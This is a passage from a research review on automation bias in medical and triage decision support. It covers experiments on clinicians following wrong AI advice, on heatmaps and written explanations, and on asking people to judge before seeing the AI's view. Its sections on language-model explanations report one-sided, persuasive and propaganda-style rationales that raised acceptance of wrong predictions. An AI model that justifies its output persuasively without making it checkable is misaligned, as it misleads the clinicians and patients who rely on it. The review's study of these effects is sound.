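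*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides even less evidence. The software it tested underlined sentences in a child's record that matched the criteria for autism, then suggested whether the child had it. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees were never right, while clinicians who had finished their training were right two-thirds of the time. The percentages imply that this comparison rests on ten decisions, four by trainees and six by trained clinicians. When the suggestion was right, the trained clinicians did slightly worse than the trainees (56% against 69%), so they may have paid less attention to the suggestions.

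Experience may also change what a doctor does with an explanation. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which physicians used an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, while less experienced people were more likely to adopt the explanation as their thinking. If the same holds in triage, a reason that helps a senior nurse find a mistake could lead a new nurse to accept it.

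### Wrong advice from an AI or from a colleague

Doctors might follow wrong advice whether it comes from an AI system or a person. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested this with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant saw eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had written all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

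The label did not significantly affect the accuracy of either group's diagnoses. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, but they relied on it just as much. A nurse who says she distrusts a triage system may also follow it anyway, so a survey of staff attitudes is a poor guide to overreliance.

Among the internal and emergency physicians, 41.7% got both of their wrong-advice cases wrong, compared with 27.5% of radiologists. Gaube and colleagues call these doctors "susceptible", but with only two cases per doctor, luck could account for many of them. If every radiologist had an even chance of getting each case wrong, 25% would get both wrong and 25% would get neither wrong, which is close to the actual figures of 27.5% and 28.3%. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted who would be susceptible, as we would also expect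 if luck played a large part. A hospital that wanted to identify nurses prone to overreliance would have to test each nurse on many more cases.

Training might help. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. In the summer of 2025, the physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

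Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

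These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted gap in reasoning scores on the other three would be about 23 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the errors reached most of the physicians even though consulting it was voluntary. The course didn't fully protect them from the errors. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with.

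The result may show the effect of inaccurate information in general, not of automation in particular. The trial can't rule this out, because both groups received AI recommendations that differed only in accuracy. It also can't show whether physicians given the planted errors did worse than they would have done alone. Sánchez rates evidence from trials that lack the necessary comparison group as a "signal", a level below a demonstrated effect.

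To separate the two accounts, researchers could give physicians identical wrong recommendations, telling some that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a colleague. If automation matters, physicians should make more errors when the advice is labelled as AI. A further group with no recommendations would show how many errors each kind of advice adds. Gaube and colleagues compared the two labels using X-rays, and their result suggests that wrong advice misleads physicians to a similar degree under either label.

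Comparing labels doesn't capture every effect of automated advice, though. Automation bias also leads people to examine less of the evidence themselves, and radiologists looked less at mammograms that an AI had wrongly cleared. Researchers would have to track what doctors read or look at under both labels to find out whether a colleague's advice has the same effect. The answer matters because, if people follow any plausible wrong statement, warning them about AI will probably help less than making advice easy to check.

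### Heatmaps that showed the model's mistake

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations could help clinicians recognize a bad model. Their 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were each to be a cause.

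Participants assessed the first two patients without AI, and their accuracy of 73.0% served as the baseline. For three of the next six patients, they also saw a standard model's predictions, and for the other three, they saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the participants also saw heatmaps marking the parts of the X-ray that the model had used.

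One of the biased models, for example, predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The table gives the change in accuracy from baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

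| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps could have undone more than half of the damage or made it slightly worse. With the standard model, the heatmaps may have added about 1.5 points, though the two intervals overlap heavily.

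The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that patients didn't have. Jabbour told the magazine that the researchers had thought the flaw was obvious and expected participants to notice it, because the model focused entirely on irrelevant parts of the X-ray.

This result counts against the idea that a faithful explanation protects people from a bad model. The heatmaps accurately showed what the biased models had used, just as an explanation naming asthma would have done for the pneumonia model described earlier. But a heatmap shows only which parts of the image the model used. A clinician who sees colour over the spine and collarbones has to work out that the model is estimating the patient's age, then conclude that it shouldn't be. The sentence "rated as likely pneumonia because the patient is over 80" would have shown them the problem directly.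 The experiment didn't test written reasons like this, so it shows only that heatmaps failed.

The participants also weren't radiologists, who might have understood the heatmaps better. A 2026 study of mammograms gives some support for this. Researchers manipulated images so that the AI would mislead radiologists, then measured how often the radiologists made a biased decision. Heatmaps cut the rate among junior readers from 41.7% to 20.0%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Senior readers were still misled in about one manipulated case in six.

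If readers saw the same images again with heatmaps, the second look could account for some of that improvement. The figures also cover only the manipulated cases. Readers who had become more suspicious of the AI in general would make fewer biased decisions but also reject more of its correct advice.

### Pointing to a region or showing a typical case

Another experiment compared two kinds of explanation, using the same eight chest X-rays and advice as Gaube and colleagues. The participants were 220 American physicians, including 132 radiologists. For each case, they opened the X-ray and then saw a diagnosis supposedly from an AI assistant called ChestAId. As before, six diagnoses were right and two were wrong.

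Half the design used local explanations, which put a box around the part of the X-ray that supported the diagnosis. The other half used global explanations, which showed the X-ray next to a typical image of the same disease and stated that the AI had found the two similar. Radiologists had made both kinds by hand, so neither showed how a real model had reached its diagnosis.

| | Box on the X-ray | Typical image |
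|---|---|---|
| Physicians correct when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physicians correct when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the advice was right, physicians did significantly better with the boxes than with the typical images. When the advice was wrong, the difference was small and not significant, with a margin of error of roughly eight points either way, so the boxes could have done appreciable harm that the experiment didn't detect. A comparison of overall accuracy would have favoured the boxes and hidden that neither kind of explanation helped most physicians catch errors.

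The researchers also combined agreement and speed into a measure called "simple trust", which was high when physicians quickly agreed with the AI. Boxes raised it whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers interpret it as reliance without verification, but a box also makes checking faster by showing the physician where to look. When the advice was wrong, though, the box often didn't mark the real problem.

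Each suggestion came with a confidence score between 65% and 94%, which the researchers had picked at random. The score therefore didn't indicate whether the advice was right, but it still affected physicians. When the advice was right, boxes helped non-radiologists only if the stated confidence was high, and radiologists only if it was low.

Participants got 25% of the wrong-advice cases right here, compared with about 44% in the earlier experiment with the same X-rays, as implied by the figures from Gaube and colleagues. Explanations may be one reason for the difference, but the physicians here also saw confidence figures, read that the AI performed as well as experts, and could accept a diagnosis prefilled by the software. Neither experiment included a group that would show which of these mattered.

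Some errors were much easier to catch than others. When the AI mistook a case of pneumonia for congestion in the lungs, 53% of physicians still got the diagnosis right, but only 14% did when it mistook a broken rib for a nodule. Gaube and colleagues suggest that physicians could have found the rib fracture by adjusting the contrast and magnifying the image, but not just by looking again at the area in the box.

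A typical image shows how the patient resembles other people with the disease that the AI has chosen. It isn't a contrastive explanation in the sense used earlier, because it doesn't compare that disease with an alternative. A physician choosing between pneumonia and congestion would also need to see a typical case of congestion.

### Other trials that varied the explanation

Several other experiments suggest that explanations can improve overall accuracy, but most don't report results separately for right and wrong advice. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Those whose AI explained its predictions had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those whose AI didn't (95% CI for the difference 1.1 to 8.3 points). Both groups detected disease at the same rate, 90.4%, so the gain seems to have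 come from fewer false alarms.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% when the AI also highlighted parts of the image. Adding the highlights did not improve accuracy significantly.

Language models can give reasons in words, whereas older systems could only colour an image. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several formats of GPT-4 advice on 20 real cases in a randomized experiment with 101 American radiologists. Radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning, according to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a news report on the experiment. This result reflects the combined effect of the diagnosis and its explanation. Asking a model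 to reason step by step can also change its diagnosis, and radiologists who receive better diagnoses will score higher even if they ignore the reasoning.

*Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared written and visual explanations and found that people performed worse when right advice came with an inaccurate explanation. Accurate explanations of wrong advice misled them into agreeing with it. A triage system could easily mislead doctors in this second way by supporting its choice of patient A with true facts when patient B should go first.

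A cited source may have a similar effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with and without a language model, and rated whether the sources it cited supported its answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% without the model to 82.6% with it. The table divides the answers by whether physicians thought at least one source supported them.

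| | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the model's right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Resisted the model's wrong answer | 92% | 35% |

Physicians were much more willing to accept an answer with a source, whether the answer was right or wrong. However, the sources weren't assigned at random. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to judge that its source supported it, which would exaggerate the difference for both right and wrong answers.

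### How often the advice is wrong

Experimenters plant far more errors than a good system makes because they need enough of them to measure. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, and in the X-ray experiments 25% were.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which pathologists worked with an AI that made mistakes at its natural rate. It was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%). By the trial's strict definition, adopting the AI's error did harm in 12 readings, which is 0.2% of all readings and one in ten of the AI's errors. The latter proportion is much lower than the planted errors would suggest, though the definitions differ.

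The results from Jabbour and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many bad predictions clinicians could receive and still benefit. Suppose a hospital's predictions are a mixture of those from the standard and biased models. Without explanations, clinicians gain 2.9 points from the first and lose 11.3 from the second, so they benefit overall if fewer than about 20% of predictions come from the biased model. With heatmaps, the gain is 4.4 and the loss 9.1, and the limit rises to about 33%. The intervals around all four figures are wide, so the improvement in the limit is uncertain. The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful, which they aren't if the biased model fails mainly with one group, such as patients over 80.

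### From one patient to two

A nurse who reverses a wrongly ordered pair of patients has corrected the error, but a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one. Accuracy after wrong advice might therefore be higher for pairs than the 25% in the X-ray experiment. A full list is harder, because 20 patients make 190 pairs and the nurse can look closely at only a few. The radiologists' eye movements suggest that the patients the system failed to flag will get the least attention.

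The nurse may also know more than the AI does. In most of these experiments, doctors and the supposed AI had the same image or case description. A triage nurse can see that patient B is grey and sweating, as Allegheny's hotline workers could hear an allegation that their model didn't use. That should make some errors easier to catch than in these experiments, although a nurse who hasn't yet looked at B has no such advantage. (Whether it helps to form a judgment before seeing the AI's is a separate matter, which these experiments weren't designed to settle.)

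Experience with a system may not reveal its mistakes. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) came closer to triage than the other experiments because its AI sorted patients into groups. In the experiment, 105 doctors treated 60 fictional patients for an invented disease. The AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, as 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Doctors learned each patient's outcome straight after deciding whether to give the drug.

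The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct rating for both was 50. Their attitudes to AI made no significant difference to how they used the drug in this experiment. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and doctors failed to realise this.

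The doctors' own decisions limited what they could learn. On average, doctors left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to see how many would have recovered without treatment. The same could happen with a triage list. If nurses rarely reassess patients near the bottom, they will seldom discover that one of them should have been near the top. And if a patient at the top does well after being seen quickly, they can't tell from that outcome alone whether the patient needed to go first.

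## How language-model explanations change what people accept

Most explanations in the experiments with doctors were marks on an image. Two experiments from 2026 instead tested paragraphs written by language models, and their results seem to conflict. In one, explanations made people follow the AI more often without making them more accurate. In the other, explanations helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones. Neither experiment involved judging a priority ordering.

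### Incomes and school results

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people through Prolific and gave each 20 predictions to judge. Half the participants read descriptions of American adults from census data and decided whether each earned more than $108,000 a year. The others read descriptions of secondary-school students and decided whether each would pass a class. OpenAI's GPT-4o made the predictions and was right about 70% of the time.

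For each task, one group saw only the prediction. A second also saw a neutral explanation, a third saw one in a persuasive style, and a fourth saw one that GPT-4o had written in the style of propaganda, with logical fallacies. In one case, all three explanations of why a student would pass cited the student's few absences and plans for university. The propaganda version added that any doubt would be "a baseless attack on this student's evident potential".

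Even the neutral explanations were largely one-sided. One predicted a high income for a manager who worked only 28 hours a week, and dismissed the short hours on the grounds that executives often get bonuses.

Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only predictions. Persuasive explanations had a similar effect, but it was not quite significant. Propaganda raised reliance less, perhaps because participants found it unconvincing.

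When an AI is right 70% of the time, following it more often would normally make people more accurate. If explanations raised acceptance of right and wrong predictions by ten percentage points each, accuracy would rise by 7 − 3 = 4 points. For accuracy to stay level, acceptance of wrong predictions has to rise more than twice as much as acceptance of right ones. An exploratory analysis found that wrong predictions accounted for much of the increase in acceptance, though an experiment of this size could also have missed a small gain in accuracy.

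Fewer people outperformed the AI when they saw explanations designed to persuade (22.5% with the persuasive style and 23.8% with propaganda) than when they saw predictions alone (30.0%) or neutral explanations (31.2%). With 80 people in each group, these differences weren't statistically significant and could easily be due to chance.

The propaganda group also took significantly longer to decide, although response times varied widely. Timing began only after the whole explanation had appeared on the screen, so the extra time doesn't include any reading people did while it was appearing.

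Some of the acceptance counted as overreliance here was probably sensible. Fok and Weld describe two identical loan applications in which one borrower repays and the other defaults. An AI that sees only the applications must be wrong about one of them, and nobody could tell which from its explanation. In the same way, a manager may earn less than the description suggests, and a participant who accepts the AI's wrong prediction has still made a reasonable choice.

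### Law-school logic questions

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 science and engineering students ten logic questions from the American law-school admission test. Each question had four answer choices, one of them demonstrably right. ChatGPT-5 had answered six of the questions correctly and four incorrectly. The researchers split the students into four groups of 20 and paid them for each right answer.

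| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Gave the right answer when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The model's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The third column is stricter than error catching as defined earlier, because a student who rejected the AI's answer and chose another wrong one got no credit. The model's explanations improved both kinds of decision, so they would also do well on the balanced score that Zhu and colleagues use. Students who saw them were the only group to beat the AI's 60%, but they still failed to correct more than half of its errors.

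The probabilities helped little, perhaps because the model often gave very high ones to wrong answers.

The model's explanations produced a large and statistically significant gain in overall accuracy, but the gain in correcting errors is less certain. Each group had 80 chances to correct the AI (20 students and four questions). Students who saw the model's explanations corrected it 38 times, and those who saw only its answers corrected it 22 times. The paper reports no test of this particular difference. It also gives the same test statistics for error correction as for overall accuracy, so one set is probably a copying mistake. No group worked without AI, so the study doesn't show how many of the four questions students would have got right by themselves.

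The researchers had asked ChatGPT-5 to explain in a sentence or two what each of the four choices said and how it related to the question, so the students saw an account of the right answer even when the model had chosen a wrong one. In the income experiment, by contrast, people saw only GPT-4o's case for the AI's prediction.

Cohen and colleagues also tested visual puzzles, in which people work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing panel from eight options. Among 100 students, those without AI got 24.6% right and those with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding explanations, heatmaps or probabilities to the AI's answer did not significantly improve accuracy.

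Students shown written explanations agreed with 84.2% of the right answers to the puzzles but corrected only 16.2% of the wrong ones. Students shown probabilities agreed with 75.8% of the right answers and corrected 37.5% of the wrong ones. The differences in error correction were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). The groups also saw different sets of puzzles, with answers from different models, so one group's wrong answers may have been easier to spot.

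In a smaller experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation or heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, while their confidence barely changed. After they saw the explanation or heatmap, their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy did not improve, at 48.8%.

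### The cost of checking

Explanations may help people catch errors when checking the explanation is easier than solving the problem alone, which would reconcile these results. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of getting it right. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will accept the AI's answer.

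For example, suppose a right answer pays 50 cents and the AI is wrong one time in five. Perfect checking would earn an average of 10 cents more per question than accepting everything. If a right answer pays one cent, checking would earn only a fifth of a cent more, and hardly anyone would find that worth much effort.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this argument in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested one. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

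- Highlighting the path didn't measurably reduce overreliance in small or medium mazes, but it did in large ones, which are much harder to solve alone.
- Giving the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right", did no better than naming the exit alone.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit.
- Raising the payment for a right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance.

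The written directions described the same kind of path as the highlighting, so the difference between them seems to come from the effort of following the words through the maze. Similar effort may be why written explanations helped so little with Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, where students had to match sentences to shapes, whereas the logic questions and their explanations were both in words.

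The income and school predictions fit the argument too. Participants could check that a student had few absences, but they couldn't tell from that whether the student would pass.

However, neither of the 2026 experiments measured the effort of checking, and the argument is easy to fit to results after the fact. Vasconcelos and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which explanations of law-school logic questions failed to reduce overreliance, and suggest that those explanations were too complicated. Fok and Weld's table of experiments classes the explanations in that study, and in several studies of income prediction, as not allowing people to check the answer. Their classification would have led us to expect failure on both tasks.

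Fok and Weld also describe a maze task that may explain the logic results better. A person has to decide which of three exits is closest. They predict that showing the shortest path to the AI's chosen exit wouldn't help much, because the person would still have to find the shortest paths to the other two. Showing all three paths would make the comparison easy. GPT-4o's case for a single prediction resembles showing one path, while ChatGPT-5's account of all four answers resembles showing all three.

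An experiment could test this by having the same model explain either its chosen answer or every answer to the same questions. *Confirmation bias* (2025) provides some related evidence. When a model's own guess was wrong, people who saw its arguments for both possible answers were more accurate than people who saw no arguments. This result came from an exploratory analysis, and the study found no evidence that people working with the model were more accurate than the model alone.

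Facts about patient A alone can't justify ranking A above patient B, just as a path to one exit of Fok and Weld's maze doesn't show whether another exit is closer. The analogy is limited because anyone can measure the shortest path through the maze, but there is often no measurable answer to which of two patients should come first.

The mazes were also easier to check than most real advice because every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake. Fok and Weld point out that an AI often makes a bad decision for a believable reason, so there is no obvious mistake to catch. Even when the reason is clearly bad, the decision may be right, and the person has to solve the problem from scratch to find out.

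People may also lack the time to check, as Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) found in *PaperTrail*. They asked 26 researchers at NASA to edit text written by a language model. One version of the software matched each claim in the model's answers to evidence in scientific papers, and the other gave ordinary citations. The first version lowered the researchers' trust in the model from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but it didn't significantly change how much of the model's text they kept.

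More than half of the researchers mentioned time pressure. They had about 20 minutes for each task, and the software was slow. Some of the text they kept may have been good, so keeping it doesn't necessarily mean they accepted an error. But the result suggests that a nurse in a crowded department could come to distrust a system's explanations and still follow its list.

### Sources people can open

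In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources separately. They asked 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from an invented AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

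| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants accepted more wrong answers than right ones in the first row because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised acceptance of both. Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by ten points, but adding an explanation reversed most of that decrease.

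Whether to include the explanation depends on how often the AI is right. By these figures, people would do better with sources alone if the AI were right less than about 57% of the time, and better with both sources and explanations if it were right more often. A hospital's system should be well above that level, so comparing overall accuracy would favour adding explanations, even though staff would then accept more of the system's errors.

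Sources can help only if they are good and people use them. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them, though people who open sources may be more careful anyway. A source can also make a wrong answer look better supported, as it seemed to do for the physicians who answered questions with a language model.

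Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. For example, Theta's wrong answer about Brazil gave the country's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, so Brazil had about half. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. Because only three explanations were contradictory, the difference may partly reflect the particular questions. Still, it suggests that specific figures can help people catch an error, and a model trained to sound consistent might leave such figures out.

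Explanations don't always increase overreliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) summarises a fact-checking experiment in which people accepted no more wrong answers with explanations than without them. Participants often used the evidence to recognise explanations that were persuasive but misleading.

### Persuasive reasons for ranking one argument above another

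Elaraby, Litman and colleagues (2024) provide the closest early evidence on orderings in *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions*. They gave nine language models pairs of arguments on the same side of a controversial topic, such as whether flu vaccination should be mandatory. Each model chose the better argument and gave its reasons. Mechanical Turk workers then compared the models' reasons and judged which were more persuasive.

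Criticising the rejected argument had the largest effect on how persuasive an explanation was. Longer explanations were also more persuasive, but this effect remained among explanations of similar length. The researchers then told a small model to write two sentences for its choice and two against the other argument. The model's average persuasiveness rank among nine sets of explanations rose from 4.3 to 6.7, where 9 is best, though GPT-4 did the judging in this part of the study.

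The models that ranked arguments most accurately weren't always the most persuasive. Llama2-70B-chat gave the most persuasive reasons, but it agreed with the human rankings less often than GPT-4 did on one of the two sets of arguments. A convincing explanation was therefore poor evidence that the model had ranked the arguments well.

The experiment didn't test whether these reasons would lead anyone to accept a ranking or notice a wrong one. It couldn't have tested the second, because the researchers kept only pairs for which all nine models had chosen the argument that people had rated higher. Every explanation therefore supported an ordering that counted as right.

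This study complicates the case for contrastive explanations. A comparison can help an operator by showing what favours each side, but it can also persuade by arguing against the alternative. The study would count both as contrast.

### Two justifications for the same order

The two patients from the weighted-sum example can illustrate the difference. A persuasive justification for putting A first might read:

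> Patient A needs to go first because A's heart tracing is alarming, and heart problems are urgent. B is older and has lower blood pressure, but B's tracing is reassuring, so B can safely wait.

A more checkable one might read:

> A is ahead of B by 5.7 to 4.5. A's heart tracing scores 8 and B's scores 2. B scores higher on blood pressure (7 to 3) and age (7 to 4). If A's tracing scored below 5.6, B would go first. Both tracings appear below. The score does not include how either patient looks.

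The first version mentions B's low blood pressure only to dismiss it, much as GPT-4o dismissed the manager's short hours. Nothing in the score shows that B can safely wait. If the system had put B first, a language model could have written an equally convincing paragraph about the dangers of low blood pressure. The second version could support the opposite order only if its numbers were different.

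Suppose a loose electrode distorted A's tracing, and a nurse looking at it thinks it deserves a 4. The nurse can learn from the second version that a 4 is enough to put B first, while the first version doesn't show how much the ordering depends on the tracing.

Nobody has tested these two versions on nurses. The second takes more effort to read, and a nurse in a hurry may look only at the first line. Showing the tracings on the same screen should help, since most participants in Kim and colleagues' study never opened a link.

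## Asking operators to judge before they see the AI's view

A nurse who already intends to follow the list may not read either justification closely. The wording of the system's reasons may therefore matter less than when the nurse sees the AI's view and what else is on the screen. Several experiments are relevant to this idea, though none tested a priority ordering.

### Judging guilt before and after the AI's assessment

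In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge how likely defendants were to be guilty. In the first experiment, 150 participants, all from Spain, each read about three crimes. Each case had seven witness statements that pointed to the same verdict, though two were somewhat ambiguous. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, without giving reasons. It was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third.

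About half the participants gave their own judgment first (high, medium or low), then saw the AI's assessment and confirmed or changed it. The others confirmed or changed the AI's assessment first, then gave their own judgment.

| | Judged first (74 people) | Saw the AI first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment right when the AI was wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Own judgments right in both cases where the AI was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |
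| Complied with the wrong assessment | 13.5% | 19.7% |
| Right when confirming or changing the wrong assessment | 43.2% | 34.2% |

The first row shows how much a wrong assessment can distort the judgment that follows it. It doesn't show that judging first protects the final decision, because the people who judged first had not yet seen the AI's mistake. Once they saw it, the number who were right fell from 49 to 32. They still did nine points better than the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant and had a margin of error of about 15 points.

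Only 25 of the 150 participants complied with the wrong assessment. Another 32 people in one group and 35 in the other neither complied nor answered correctly, so they must have chosen "medium". The AI's mistake made many people unsure without persuading them, so counting only compliance would miss much of the harm. A nurse who has to put one of two patients first has no middle option, and we can't tell from this experiment what people would choose without one.

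The second experiment had 260 Spanish speakers from several countries, nine cases and clearer evidence. In the three cases where the AI was wrong, people who judged first again made better initial judgments. When the evidence pointed to innocence, for example, they put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for people who had already seen the AI's assessment. But the advantage disappeared once both groups had seen the assessment. In the group that judged first, 21.1% complied with at least one wrong assessment, compared with 24.2% in the other group, and 31.3% got all three cases right, compared with 29.5%.

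Agudo and colleagues modelled the task on RisCanvi, a system that assesses prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. They cite a report that officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, so compliance may be much higher at work than in the experiments. They suggest letting people decide first, using the AI as a second opinion, and having a third party settle disagreements. The experiments support using a third party, since many people who had judged correctly deferred to the AI when they had to settle the disagreement themselves.

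### Making people think first

An earlier experiment did find a benefit for final decisions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. It also listed possible replacements, with figures for how much each would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste.

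In two simple designs, this advice appeared at once. Three other designs used what the researchers call cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick decisions to make people think:

- People chose unaided, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- People saw the advice only if they clicked a button.
- People waited 30 seconds for the advice to appear.

The ratings in the last three rows are on a five-point scale.

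| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| Would like to use it often | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trusted the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |

The explanations were the same in the simple and forcing designs, so changing how people got the advice was enough to make them catch more errors. They still caught far fewer errors than people working without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that cognitive forcing also made people reject more good advice. A quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, so accuracy when the AI was right must have fallen from about 72% to 67%.

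The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the benefit may have come from interrupting people in general rather than from having them judge first. In the exercise experiment, people who chose first followed wrong advice as often as everyone else.

On average, people found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but the drops in trust and in willingness to use the system were not significant. However, when the AI's advice was wrong, people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A hospital that chose its software by staff ratings could therefore end up with a design that leads staff to catch fewer of the AI's errors.

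Cognitive forcing reduced trust mainly among people who enjoy demanding mental work, from 3.89 to 3.56, while other people's trust stayed at 3.93. Those who enjoy such work were also the only ones who became significantly better at the whole task, including choosing the best replacement, when the AI was wrong.

Asking for an early judgment may work by letting people form a view they can later compare with the AI's. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud as they worked with an AI on two prediction tasks. Participants overrode the AI because they had a strong sense of the right answer, saw that its explanation relied on the wrong features, or knew of something it was bad at. Explanations that listed influential features led people to accept more wrong predictions. Showing two similar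 past cases, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each, reduced overreliance and disrupted people's own thinking less.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Making people judge first only delays the recommendation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes systems that usually give no recommendation. The person names each option they want to consider, and the system gives the evidence for and against it.

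In Miller's example, software narrows seven possible diagnoses of a skin lesion to three without choosing one. When a doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the software shows that the lesion's colour, scarring and bleeding support this diagnosis, while its itchiness and asymmetric shape count against it.

Miller criticises contrastive explanations because they usually defend the machine's choice against each alternative, without giving the best case for an alternative or comparing two options the machine rejected. The invented explanation that "B can safely wait", for example, doesn't give the best case for B.

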